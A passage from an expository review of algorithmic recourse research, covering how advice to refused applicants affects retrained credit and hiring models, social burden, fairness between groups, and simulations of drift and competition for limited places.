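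The other assumption is that unmeasured influences stay exactly the same and that a person's new features reveal as much about these influences as her old ones did. For example, suppose GitHub activity equals a fixed bonus for having a degree plus a person's talent. The company can subtract the bonus, so it can recover her talent as well after she graduates as before. Models that add or multiply unmeasured influences linearly have this property. The earlier degree example does not, because all graduates in it are equally active, so their activity doesn't reveal their autonomy.

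Real cases probably fall between these two assumptions. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a student who fails an exam and is told to attend office hours before trying again two weeks later. Her ability will be much the same at the second attempt, but her sleep and stress may have changed. A student who fails once and then scores 70 is probably weaker than one who scores 70 at the first attempt, because the earlier fail is further evidence about her ability. If a model uses only the latest score, a large number of repeat candidates would lower its prediction for everyone who scores 70.

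### Acceptance rates in simulations

The same paper tested how much of this matters in six simulated settings, each with one cause feature and one effect feature. In five of them the data were invented. For the sixth, a college predicts first-year grades, and the simulation uses a linear model fitted to real student records. Refused applicants followed counterfactual explanations, causal recourse (the cheapest action likely to bring approval) or improvement-focused recourse (the cheapest action likely to make them qualified). The institution then retrained on data of which a third came from people who had followed the advice. The table gives the average fall in the share of these people whom the model approved, over ten runs:

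| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse, individual version | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | 94 points | 93 points | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | 85 points | 85 points | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added noise | 88 points | 87 points | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied noise | 1 point | 16 points | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 points | 98 points | 0 |
| College grades | 81 points | 81 points | 0 |

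A second version of causal recourse, which needs only the causal graph, lost 79 points in the college setting. The original model would thus have approved almost everyone who followed the older kinds of advice, but the retrained model would have refused them.

The nonlinear setting with multiplied noise is an exception. Among people with the features that counterfactual explanations recommended, the chance of being qualified fell by 16 points on average, but the approval rate fell by only one point. A lower chance affects applicants only if it puts them below the threshold. In the cubic setting, people who followed the individual version of improvement-focused recourse had better outcomes than others with the same features, by 21 points on average, which did them no harm.

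These results are good evidence that changing effect features can be disastrous for applicants, but not that it usually is. The simulations made effect features easier to change, so the older methods always recommended changing them. Improvement-focused recourse was given the true causal model or graph. The institution also learned the outcomes of people it had refused, which a bank cannot do. This last point matters less in the degree example, because the company invites every new graduate before it retrains and can see their outcomes.

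### Retraining with a known causal graph

Avasarala and colleagues ask when an institution that repeatedly gives advice and retrains its model will reach a stable one. Their model predicts a score $w^\top x$ from features $x$ with weights $w$. An action $a$ changes the features by $G_x^\top a$ and the true outcome by $G_y^\top a$. The matrix $G_x$ adds up the effects along every path in the causal graph, so it can include both the effect of a better education on income and the resulting effect on savings.

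The institution recommends the action with the greatest gain in score after subtracting a cost of $a^\top C a/\kappa$, where $C$ holds the costs of changing each feature and a larger $\kappa$ makes all changes cheaper. The best action is

$$a^*=\frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x w$$

Because the action depends on the weights, each new model leads to new advice and new data. Avasarala and colleagues apply the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues and find that retraining is sure to converge if

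$$\kappa<\frac{\gamma}{\beta\Lambda},\qquad \Lambda=\lVert C^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert G_x\rVert\left(\lVert G_x\rVert+\lVert G_y\rVert\right)$$

The limit is lower when changes take little effort or spread widely through the graph. It is also lower when changes strongly affect the true outcome, so even genuine improvement can keep a model from stabilizing.

They tested this on records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, condensed into six features such as payment history and credit limit. Retraining settled within a few rounds for every value of $\kappa$ they tried. On a simulated set of loan applications with seven features, it settled quickly for small values of $\kappa$ but did not settle at 5, 10 or 15. Taking a small step towards the new best fit each round, instead of adopting it fully, worked better. The changes between steps shrank steadily on both data sets, although some runs ended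 before the model had fully settled.

The formula guarantees convergence only for values of $\kappa$ up to about 0.00000001. The smallest value at which retraining failed was about 500 million times larger. The gap is so wide because the guarantee relies on a worst-case estimate of $\beta$. Perdomo and colleagues ran into a milder version of the same problem when they simulated strategic loan applicants with real credit records. Only one of the strengths they tried, 0.01, met their condition. A bank could use the formula to see what makes retraining less stable, but it would have to find the actual limit by experiment.

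In these tests, stable models performed nearly as well as the best models that a long random search could find, and their advantage over a model that ignored recourse grew as changes became easier to make. But the Taiwan data contain no responses to advice. Avasarala and colleagues replaced the record of who defaulted with probabilities predicted by a logistic regression, and also used regression to estimate the effect of each action. The test shows that the method works if those estimates are right, but it doesn't show that real borrowers would respond this way.

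The instability may also arise partly because everyone in the model moves by the same amount. In an ordinary regression with a constant term, this shift would change only the constant, and retraining would settle after a round or two. Avasarala and colleagues' model has no constant term, so the weights change instead. In real recourse, only people who were refused move, which can change the weights of any model, as the example of the degree shows.

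### Unknown causes and repeated advice

All these recourse results assume the causal relationships are known. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the exact equations that link the variables. Plečko and colleagues give two sets of equations that help show why. In both, a feature such as attending a course raises test scores by one point on average, and applicants need a score of 1 to pass. In one, the course adds a point to everyone's score, so a person who scored −0.5 reaches 0.5 and fails again. In the other, the course helps weak students most, and the same person reaches 1.5 and passes.

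The two versions produce identical records. Even a trial that randomly assigned people to the course could not distinguish the two versions if it compared only the scores afterwards. Distinguishing them requires comparing the same person's scores before and after. A bank that keeps old applications can do this for people who apply again, and Plečko and colleagues develop methods for such paired data.

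If a hidden factor such as ambition affects both degrees and skill, advice about causes can fail for reasons beyond the two sources of invalidity. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (2021) shows that an institution can then calculate only a range for the effect of an action. The method also requires every recorded variable to take a limited number of values. A cautious bank could recommend only actions for which the bottom of the range is good enough, but it might find few that qualify.

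Performative validity also covers only one round of advice and one update, whereas people may apply many times. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) designs advice for repeated applications. In the degree example, problems appear as early as the second round. After retraining, the company invites only people who are active on GitHub and have no degree. Graduates cannot give up their degrees, so they have no recourse. Applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity can still get an invitation, most easily by installing the tool that posts to GitHub automatically.

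## Who gains and who pays

When the company in the degree example retrained its model, it made fewer mistakes but refused 65 qualified graduates. The error rate measures the company's results fairly well, but not what applicants spend on getting approved, which of them succeed, or how many people become qualified.

### The price of an accurate rule

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a rule costs the people it ought to approve. The social burden of a rule $f$ is

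$$\mathcal{B}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x':\ f(x')=1} c(x,x')\ \middle|\ Y=1\right]$$

or the expected cost that qualified people must bear to get approved. Anyone whom the rule approves without a change counts as zero. Someone who finds the change too expensive still counts at its full cost, so the measure doesn't depend on a guess about who will respond.

In the earlier bank example, only people who start at 60 points or above will repay, and anyone can add up to 10 points by gaming the score.

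| Bar | False approvals per 100 applicants | False refusals per 100 applicants | Social burden, in points per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 2.8 |

A bar at 75 is worse than one at 70 for both the bank and qualified applicants. Between 60 and 70, however, the bank can reduce its mistakes only by making qualified applicants spend more. Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general when people game the rule, provided that looking more likely to repay always costs something and looking less likely costs nothing. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that ignores it also has a higher social burden.

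They conclude that institutions should often choose a bar in between. In the table, raising the bar by the first five points removes half of the false approvals and adds a quarter of the burden. One of their examples is an aid organisation that decides whom to help after a natural disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their features, so a high bar would be cruel, but a low one would let others use up scarce supplies.

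Social burden leaves out everyone who is unqualified, which makes it a good measure of the burden gaming places on honest applicants but a poor one of what recourse achieves. If advice turned a thousand unqualified applicants into reliable borrowers, the measure would not include their gain. Milli and colleagues accept that a burden on qualified people may be justified if the same rule leads unqualified people to improve.

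### Unequal starting points and unequal costs

The burden can fall more heavily on one group even if the rule treats everyone alike. One reason is that qualified people in some groups look less qualified than they are. For example, careless applicants tend to make grammatical mistakes in job applications, but so do careful applicants writing in a foreign language. A company that counts mistakes will therefore underrate these careful applicants, and the higher its standard, the more they have to do to make up for it.

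Credit scores show the same pattern. Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and found that among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, the gap in social burden between the two groups widens as the lender raises the score it requires. The calculation uses real scores but an assumed difficulty of raising them.

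Gaining a point may also be harder for some people than for others. Paying off debt, for example, raises a credit score but is harder on a lower income. If every change is $\kappa$ times as hard for one group as for the other, and qualified people in both groups start with the same features, the gap in burden is $(\kappa-1)$ times the burden on the better-off group. With $\kappa=2$, raising the bar in the table from 65 to 70 makes the gap about four times as large.

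*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) studies how an institution's mistakes change when raising a score costs some applicants more than others. Its main example is the SAT, an American college entrance test. Some families can pay for coaching that raises scores without preparing students any better for college. Suppose advantaged applicants can add 10 points to their score and disadvantaged applicants only 5, while the true standard is 60 for both groups.

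| Bar | False approvals per 100 advantaged applicants | False refusals per 100 disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 | 0 |
| 67 | 3 | 2 |
| 70 | 0 | 5 |

If the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is the same in every row, so the institution can't use it to choose between them. It can only choose between admitting unqualified advantaged people and rejecting qualified disadvantaged people. Hu and colleagues prove that every sensible rule makes only these two kinds of mistakes whenever changes cost one group at least as much as the other. The proof covers rules with a single feature, or with several if costs are linear. It also assumes that the institution knows everyone's costs and cannot set a separate threshold for each group, so the mistakes come from the unequal costs and not from poor data.

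### A subsidy that hurts the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues show that both groups can end up worse off if an institution tries to fix this by paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs. In their example, on a scale from 0 to 100, advantaged applicants are qualified if they score at least 40 and disadvantaged applicants if they score at least 30. The standards differ because past disadvantage can lower the scores of equally able people.

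Without a subsidy, the institution does best with a bar at about 40. It judges all disadvantaged applicants correctly but approves unqualified advantaged applicants who start between 27 and 40. With a subsidy, it pays 44% of disadvantaged applicants' costs and raises the bar to about 55. It judges all advantaged applicants correctly but refuses qualified disadvantaged applicants who start between 30 and 35. If the groups are equally large, the subsidy reduces the institution's mistakes from about 6.4 to 2.4 per hundred applicants.

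A disadvantaged applicant who starts at 35 gets approved with or without the subsidy. But the bar is higher with the subsidy, so she has to improve much more and spends about 99% of what approval is worth to her, up from about 47%. Advantaged applicants also lose, because they face the higher bar without any help, and only the institution gains.

Hu and colleagues point out that subsidies don't always have this effect, and that an institution can prevent it by judging people as it did before. Their subsidy also pays for gaming. A subsidy for real improvement could have a better result because it can increase the number of qualified people.

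### Why an institution may withhold advice

*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) studies applicants who can either improve or cheat. A refused applicant may follow the institution's advice, which really does make her more likely to succeed, or misreport her features to match those of someone the institution has approved. Applicants learn about each other's features from sites such as GradCafe, where people share their university application results. Recourse advice makes copying easier because it describes people who only just qualify, whom refused applicants can most easily imitate.

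Suppose a bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 1 unit from a default. A refused applicant has a 20% chance of repaying, or 70% if she follows the bank's advice. If the bank then lends to her, it expects to gain 0.4 units if she followed the advice and to lose 0.6 if she only appeared to. Publishing the advice is therefore profitable only if more than 60% of the people who respond actually follow it. If ten people respond and half of them only appear to follow it, the expected number of people able to repay rises by 2.5, but the bank expects to lose 1 unit in total, so it won't publish the advice if it considers only its own profit.

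Chen and colleagues prove that when an institution's decision rule is better than guessing, each person who follows advice increases the institution's expected gain. However, a bank only breaks even on honest applicants whose advice took them just to the decision boundary, so it has more reason than the theorem implies to withhold the advice that is easiest to follow.

Simulations of these choices used records of law students, incomes and German borrowers. As the institution gave advice to more of the people it had refused, a smaller share of them generally chose to improve and a larger share chose to copy. People who receive no advice must rely on what others share, which may describe a more expensive route than the one that would have suited them. In the simulations, the differences in recourse and its cost tended to favour white law students, men in the income data and younger borrowers.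 Because the costs of improving and copying were random numbers, the results show how withholding advice could widen such differences, but not how large they are in practice.

In this model, subsidies such as free financial training from a government help by making it cheaper to improve but not to copy. As the subsidy approaches the full cost of improving, everyone improves and nobody copies. Smaller subsidies can widen the gap between groups, because the people who use them are mostly those who could almost afford to improve already.

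These results differ from those of Hu and colleagues because the two models allow different responses. Chen and colleagues keep the rule and the publicly known features fixed when they prove that subsidies help. In Hu and colleagues' example, the subsidy did harm because the institution made its rule stricter. A government that subsidises recourse should therefore check whether lenders become stricter afterwards.

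### What equal recourse could mean

Which differences between groups are unfair depends on what one compares. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, compare the average distance from refused people to the decision boundary. They look for an accurate rule that satisfies

$$\left|\,r(G_1^-)-r(G_2^-)\,\right|\le\epsilon$$

where $r(G^-)$ is that average for the refused members of a group. They do this by adding a penalty for unequal distances when they train the model. For models that don't allow such a penalty, they give less weight to refused people who are far from the boundary, so that retraining moves the boundary towards them.

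The penalty worked much better on the training data than on new data. With linear models on four data sets, it reduced the gap by 52% to 90% on the training data, but by only 0% to 29% on new data. More flexible models reduced it by 23% to 55% on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than about 1%. The reweighting method often reduced the gap further, but on two data sets it lowered accuracy by up to about 7%.

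Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equal recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, because that complaint assumes the bar was right. This is a fair reply if the rule underrates a group, but recourse can be unequal even when the bar is right. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups that have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. Everyone above the average deserves a credit card and everyone below it does not, so a bank that sets its bar at the average makes no mistakes and approves half of each group. Yet the refused people in the more varied group are on average twice as far from the bar as those in the other group.

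The bank could equalise these distances only by making mistakes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that changes outside the model, such as subsidies or tax breaks for a particular group, may sometimes be a better remedy.

They also object that distance ignores the knock-on effects of an action, and would instead equalise the average cost of the lowest-cost action under a causal model. The applicant described earlier could get approved with a raise of \$10,000 because she saves 30% of her salary. Someone with the same figures who can save only 20% of a raise, perhaps because she supports her parents, would need \$12,500. Both are equally far from the boundary, so only the causal measure shows the difference. But the causal measure requires a causal graph, which institutions rarely have.

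In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (AAAI 2026), Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues point out that both criteria average over refused people, so neither depends on how many people the institution refuses. If a bank refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another of the same size, it can satisfy either criterion even though ten times as many people in the second group have to change. The averages also treat someone who would have repaid like someone who would have defaulted, so people end up having to change because of the bank's mistakes.

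They therefore prefer social burden, which they write for each group as

$$\text{average cost for qualified people who are refused}\times(1-\text{share of qualified people approved})$$

They would also rather reduce the burden on the worst-off group than equalise burdens across groups, because an institution can achieve equality by increasing the burden on the other groups.

This criterion is also incomplete. In the example of the two income groups, the social burden is zero for both, because the bank refuses nobody who deserves a card. Social burden measures who is harmed by the institution's mistakes, whereas the cost criteria mostly measure how much unqualified people have to change to be accepted. Someone who cares about recourse as a way to become qualified needs the cost criteria too.

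### An algorithm that reduces the burden

Barrainkua and colleagues turn their criterion into a training method called MISOB, short for "minimax social burden". It starts with an ordinary trained model and repeats two steps. For every qualified person whom the model refuses, it calculates the cost $b_i$ of the recommended change. It then retrains the model with the weight

$$1+\alpha N\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

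on each of the $N$ people in the data, where $b_i$ is zero for everyone else. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and one person in a hundred bears a tenth of the total burden, she counts four times as much as someone who bears none. The method doesn't use race or gender, so an institution can apply it without collecting that information.

They tested it on the Adult data, which Barrainkua and colleagues use to predict who has a high income, with a small neural network, three ways of finding advice and ten random splits of the data. These are the results with $\alpha$ at 0.3:

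| Groups compared | Method of finding advice | Burden on the worst-off group, before and after | Gap in burden, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Growing Spheres | 4.56, 3.01 | 0.03, 0.85 | 81%, 82% |
| Race | Wachter and colleagues | 1.28, 0.79 | 0.01, 0.16 | 81%, 82% |
| Gender | Growing Spheres | 4.73, 2.59 | 0.54, 0.33 | 81%, 82% |
| Gender | Wachter and colleagues | 1.29, 0.79 | 0.04, 0.21 | 81%, 82% |
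| Race and gender | Growing Spheres | 5.13, 3.37 | 1.79, 1.32 | 81%, 82% |
| Race and gender | Wachter and colleagues | 1.40, 0.98 | 0.27, 0.45 | 81%, 82% |

Across all nine combinations of groups and advice methods, the burden on the worst-off group fell by 27% to 45%. The gap between groups grew in six of the nine, which supports the argument that a small gap can hide a bad result for everyone.

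Barrainkua and colleagues claim that the method does this without compromising accuracy. The figures in the table support this, although accuracy fell in some tests when $\alpha$ was above 0.5. But the mix of mistakes can change a lot even when accuracy stays the same. About 24% of people in the Adult data have high incomes, and the model went from approving roughly a third of them to well over half. False refusals must have fallen from about 16 to about 10 per hundred people. The total number of mistakes fell by only about one per hundred, so false approvals, which the paper doesn't report, must have risen from roughly 3 to roughly 8.

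If these were loans and a false approval cost four times as much as a false refusal, the weighted total would have risen from about 28 to about 42. In effect, the method makes the rule more lenient. That may well be the right thing to do, but a strict lender would see the extra false approvals as a drawback.

The accuracy figures also describe people before anyone acts on the recourse advice, so we can't tell from them whether the rule stays accurate afterwards. And the method requires data on which refused applicants were qualified, which a bank never gets.

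The paper also compares MISOB with the correction from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which equalises approval rates among qualified people. This correction usually increased the burden on the worst-off group, in one case from 4.73 to 24.46. But the comparison is hard to trust. In the gender tests, the reported rates imply that the corrected rule approved nobody. Its accuracy would then be 76%, but the paper reports 80%.

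### Autonomy and the harm of default

Knowing that a refusal is not final has a value that none of these measures include. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) gives the example of someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support her family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and she can make a new one only if she knows what would change the bank's decision.

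"The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse" argues that recourse is valuable even to people who never use it, because those who can count on it can plan years ahead and trust the institutions they depend on. The paper compares recourse with friendship, which is valuable partly because of what a friend would do if things went wrong. It makes a similar argument from dignity, which in the tradition of Immanuel Kant rests on a person's ability to choose her own goals and direct her own life. It uses "recourse" broadly, to include appeals against wrong data.

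The opposing argument is that recourse harms people by getting them loans they can't repay. Milli and colleagues mention this danger as a reason to leave unqualified people's costs out of social burden, and Fokkema and colleagues use it to argue against recourse itself.

The argument from autonomy works only if the advice is good. The woman in the example wants a car and a job, and approval is only a step towards them. If she follows advice that changes the decision but not her ability to repay, her plan still fails later and leaves her in debt. Autonomy is therefore a good reason to offer advice that makes people better qualified, but a weak reason to tell them the easiest way to reverse the decision.

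Advice also has to stay valid long enough for people to act on it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that an institution honour its advice until a stated date, even if it has since adopted a stricter rule. In the degree example, the company would then have to invite all 55 people who got a degree on its advice, although only ten of them are qualified. An institution loses little by keeping such a promise if most people who follow its advice end up qualified, so the promise would give institutions a reason to find better advice. It could also give them another reason to withhold advice, unless the law requires them to give it.

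Some advice is too demanding. An aspiring pilot with poor eyesight might learn that she could qualify after a risky operation, and blame herself if she decides against it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest setting a limit on how burdensome a recommended change should be. If even the least burdensome change exceeded the limit, the institution would explain it but warn that it is probably not worth pursuing. If this happened to many people, it would be a sign that the problem lies with society or the rule rather than with them.

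They also consider the objection that poor people need recourse most often but have the least time and money to use it. They reply that wealthy people already have recourse through lawyers and personal connections, so the aim is to distribute it more fairly. This is a good reason to offer advice to everyone, but advice alone won't achieve that aim if some people don't have the time or money to follow it.

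Based on the credit-score figures used earlier, the argument from harm is strong against lenient lenders but weak against strict ones if people comply. Those figures leave out effects on the rest of a person's life. They also don't apply to decisions such as job interviews, where an applicant approved by mistake may lose little more than an afternoon.

If a 50% chance of default is too dangerous for a person who followed advice, it is just as dangerous for someone who had the same chance all along, and the bank should require a lower chance of default from both. Harm is a reason to oppose recourse in particular only when people who follow advice are more likely to default than others with the same features.

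The bank could leave the choice to the applicant if it told her how likely she would be to repay after making the recommended change. She needs this probability to decide whether the loan is worth the risk, but a counterfactual explanation doesn't include it. The bank would have to estimate it from how the change affects repayment. If it quoted the usual chance of repayment for people with her new features, it would mislead applicants whose changes improved their score but not their chance of repaying.

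## Simulations of many people using recourse

The standard credit and income data sets describe people who never received recourse advice. To find out what might happen if many of them followed it, researchers train a model on such data and replace some refused people's features with the recommended ones. They then assign these people new outcomes, retrain the model and repeat the process, sometimes dozens of times.

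The results of these simulations depend heavily on how they assign outcomes. In the earlier example of a hundred applicants, mistakes rose from 24 to 29 if the twenty people who followed the advice complied, and to 34 if they were defiant. A simulation that records all twenty as good borrowers would count only 19 mistakes. Simulations therefore can't show whether advice makes people better borrowers, because the researcher has already decided that. They can show what would follow from that decision, such as how far a retrained model drifts and what happens to people who never changed anything.

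### Fifty rounds of advice and retraining

Altmeyer, Angela and colleagues (2023) ran this cycle for fifty rounds in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*. In each round they picked a random 5% of the people with a bad recorded outcome, changed their features as advised, recorded them as successes and trained the model further on the new data. Nobody new joined, and by the end most of the people who started with bad outcomes had had their features changed.

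They used four invented data sets of 1,000 points each and samples of 5,000 from three real ones. Two of the real data sets concern credit. The third covers house prices in Californian districts, which obviously can't follow advice. The advice came from five methods:

- The method of Wachter and colleagues served as the baseline.
- DiCE produces several different suggestions, from which the simulation picked one at random.
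- REVISE and CLUE use a second model, trained to generate realistic combinations of features, and search among those.
- A "greedy" method changes features so as to make the model as confident of approval as possible.

Altmeyer and colleagues then measured the retrained models' F-scores on data kept out of the simulation. The F-score combines the share of approvals that are correct with the share of qualified people who get approved. On invented data with two overlapping groups, it fell by 5 to 10 percentage points even with REVISE and CLUE, which did best. The final models also classified up to a quarter of the people differently from the original models. On real data, the largest average fall was more than 10 points, for credit-card default. But when a clear gap separated the two groups, the F-score hardly changed, probably because the decision boundary can move within the gap without causing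 errors.

Much of this drift comes from how they recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 people are near the decision boundary and 50 of them repay. If another 100 people follow advice that moves them near the boundary, and all of them are recorded as repaying, the recorded repayment rate rises to 75%. The retrained model therefore shifts its boundary towards the people it used to refuse. The next applicants need a smaller change, and some are approved without changing anything. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a bank that ends up lending to more people, who are less creditworthy on average.

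This assumption is more optimistic than compliance. If the responses were compliant, half of the newcomers would default and the best possible model would not change. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as a limitation. It also affects what the F-score means, because they tested the models only on people who had not moved. If everyone who followed the advice became a good borrower, the bank would be right to approve them all, but the test doesn't count those correct decisions. The fall in the F-score measures how much worse the model becomes at judging everyone else.

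### Making applicants pay for the drift

Altmeyer and colleagues treat this drift as an external cost, which one person's recourse imposes on others, and suggest including it when choosing the advice:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell(f(x'),+1)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{cost}(x')+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{extcost}(x')$$

The first term penalises features $x'$ that fall short of approval, the second penalises the applicant's effort, and the third penalises harm to others. The paper tests two versions of the third term. ClaPROAR penalises advice that leads to features on which the model has a high loss, and a "gravitational" method draws people towards the average features of the approved group. The paper also tests simply raising the required predicted chance of success from 50% to 90%.

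On the overlapping groups, all three remedies reduced the drift at least as well as REVISE and CLUE, and combining them with those methods helped further. The results on real data were weaker, although ClaPROAR limited the loss of performance on two of the three data sets. REVISE and CLUE did not reduce model drift on real data, perhaps because realistic combinations are harder to learn there.

The remedies probably work in part because they make the recorded outcomes less wrong. Someone who reaches a point where 90% of people repay is nearly as good a borrower as the simulation assumes. But she has to change more than approval alone requires, so the remedies shift the burden from other people to her.

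### Training a model so that recourse exists

An institution could also change the model instead of the advice. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, train a model to offer recourse to as many people as possible. They adapt adversarial training, which engineers normally use to stop small changes in the data from flipping a model's decision. Here the aim is for small changes to flip refusals:

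$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(g_\theta(x+\delta),1)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss of a model $g_\theta$. The second term is small if some permitted change $\delta$ would get the person approved. In their experiments, a permitted change affects only one or two features and shifts each by at most 0.75 standard deviations. The table compares ordinary training with their method at $\lambda=0.8$, averaged over three random splits of the data. The last column uses the search method of Wachter and colleagues.

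| Data | Accuracy, before and after | Refused people with recourse, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 83.0%, 78.7% | 21%, 50% |
| COMPAS (low risk of reoffending) | 66.7%, 56.5% | 58%, 100% |
| Bail (low risk of reoffending) | 64.3%, 62.9% | 32%, 100% |
| German credit | 60.0%, 52.7% | 80%, 86% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that their method provides recourse without sacrificing accuracy. That is roughly true for the bail data but not for the other datasets. On the COMPAS data, the reported precision and recall imply that the share of people approved rose from about 72% to 98%. For every hundred people, false refusals fell from about 8 to fewer than one, while false approvals rose from about 25 to 43. The new model was only about one percentage point more accurate than approving everyone. On the bail data, the original model already approved about 95% of people, so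 approving more could reduce its accuracy only slightly. On the German data, even the original model was less accurate than refusing everyone.

Ross and colleagues can also guarantee recourse by adjusting the approval threshold on separate data until, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people are either approved or have recourse. On the Adult data, this lowered the F-score of the ordinary model from 0.70 to 0.40 and that of their own model from 0.64 to 0.53, but it made little difference on the other three data sets. They note that an institution could meet the guarantee trivially by approving everyone.

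All these figures describe people before they act. The second term of the formula trains the model to approve people after a small change, but no data show that such a change makes them qualified. Ross and colleagues instead checked whether the recommended features looked realistic, though an applicant with realistic features may still default. Classifiers trained to distinguish these from real people's features were right only 47% to 56% of the time, which is close to guessing.

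Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, add the cost of recourse and fairness between groups to the training objective. In one of their examples, equal costs were not enough to make a model fair. They trained it on simulated mortgage data to equalize the average cost of recourse for refused men and women, but it refused 90% of the qualified women and 70% of the qualified men, and more of the refused women had no recourse.

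### Competing for a fixed number of places

The drift in Altmeyer and colleagues' simulation makes approval easier, which is possible only if the institution can approve more people. Suppose instead that 100 people apply for 40 places. The institution ranks them by score and accepts the top 40, so the lowest accepted score becomes the threshold. A refused applicant who does exactly what she was advised to do only matches that score. To get a place, she usually has to score higher than someone who would otherwise have been accepted, and that person loses their place.

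*Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulates such a competition over fifty rounds. The simulation starts with 100 applicants and offers ten places in each round. Those who get a place leave, and between eight and twelve newcomers arrive. The main measure, "recourse reliability", is the share of people reaching the previous round's threshold who then get a place.

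In one version, each refused person either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. When about half or more of them acted and at least nine newcomers arrived in each round, reliability fell close to zero, although the bar barely moved, because more people reached the bar than there were places. For example, if 45 of the 90 people refused in the first round reach the bar, they compete for ten places, so at most 22% of them can succeed. In the next round, the 35 who missed out compete with about 22 others who have now reached the bar, so at most about 17% can succeed.

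In this version, reliability falls because too many people follow the same advice. In their summary, Fonseca and colleagues attribute the low reliability to recourse being harder to carry out, but a higher value of the relevant parameter in their formula makes people more likely to act.

In other versions, people could do more or less than the advice required. Reliability was then generally higher but less predictable. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the threshold for getting a place tended to fall, so some people had worked harder than necessary. An institution could use such a simulation to warn applicants, since it can count its new and returning applicants and measure how much the returning ones improve.

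Jabbari looks for better advice in this situation, using four real and two invented data sets. Advice to reach the old bar took effort to follow but hardly raised people's chance of getting a place. The institution can instead set a higher target and advise only some people to aim for it. In data on Californian incomes, with places for 40% of people, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units increased the acceptance rate of refused people from 10% to 51% and the average effort from 0.05 to 1.11 units. At the higher limit, giving everyone the same target instead of personal ones worked about as well and took an average of only 0.61 units, so personal targets were not worth the extra effort there.

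Choosing whom to advise also gave men and women unequal chances in the Adult data. The method advised 84% of the refused men who could reach the old acceptance threshold, but 67% of the refused women who could. The acceptance rate rose by about 23 percentage points for refused men and 11 for refused women. The method included no requirement to treat the groups equally.

With 40 places and 60 refused applicants, at most two thirds of those refused could get in, even with perfect advice, and only if all 40 people who had places lost them.

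### When competition changes the model

*Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines competition for limited places with retraining after each round. The retraining uses the model's own decisions as the correct answers, so the people with the highest scores count as successes until the places are filled, and everyone else counts as a failure.

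Some people then improve their features but still count as failures because others did better. The next model is trained to refuse people like them, so it is stricter. In the simulations, the original model approved about half of a fixed test group, but after many rounds the retrained model refused most of them. Altmeyer and colleagues found the opposite because they recorded everyone who followed the advice as a success.

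Liu and colleagues prove that once someone who followed advice takes one of the places, a stricter model can be more accurate on the new data, where "accurate" means only that it agrees with the previous model's ranking. This may fairly describe an employer that trains a model on its own hiring decisions. But a lender that trains on repayment would not record someone as a defaulter just because it had run out of money to lend. They also tested two remedies, one for how the data are labelled and one for how the model learns from them, and report that these reduce the effort recourse requires by about 70%.

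Competition can also make a model rely more on things people can't change. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, study an institution whose scoring weights are proportional to the average features of the people it selects. Those people therefore determine both the bar and the direction in which everyone else has to improve. The minimum cost for a refused applicant is

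$$c=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\lVert w_A\rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is how far her score is below the bar and $w_A$ contains the weights on the features she can change. If the gap doubles and those weights halve, the cost is sixteen times as high.

In Yang and Zhu's example, a university selects applicants by college grades, which are fixed, and by scores on the GRE, an admission test with a maximum score of 340. Refused applicants improve their test scores quickly for about twenty rounds, then more slowly as they approach the maximum. By round 40, grades count for relatively more in the decision. Yang and Zhu show that such a process can end with decisions that depend only on fixed features, which leaves refused people with no recourse. They don't model how well anyone does at university, so we can't tell from the example whether the university selects better students.

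### Several institutions

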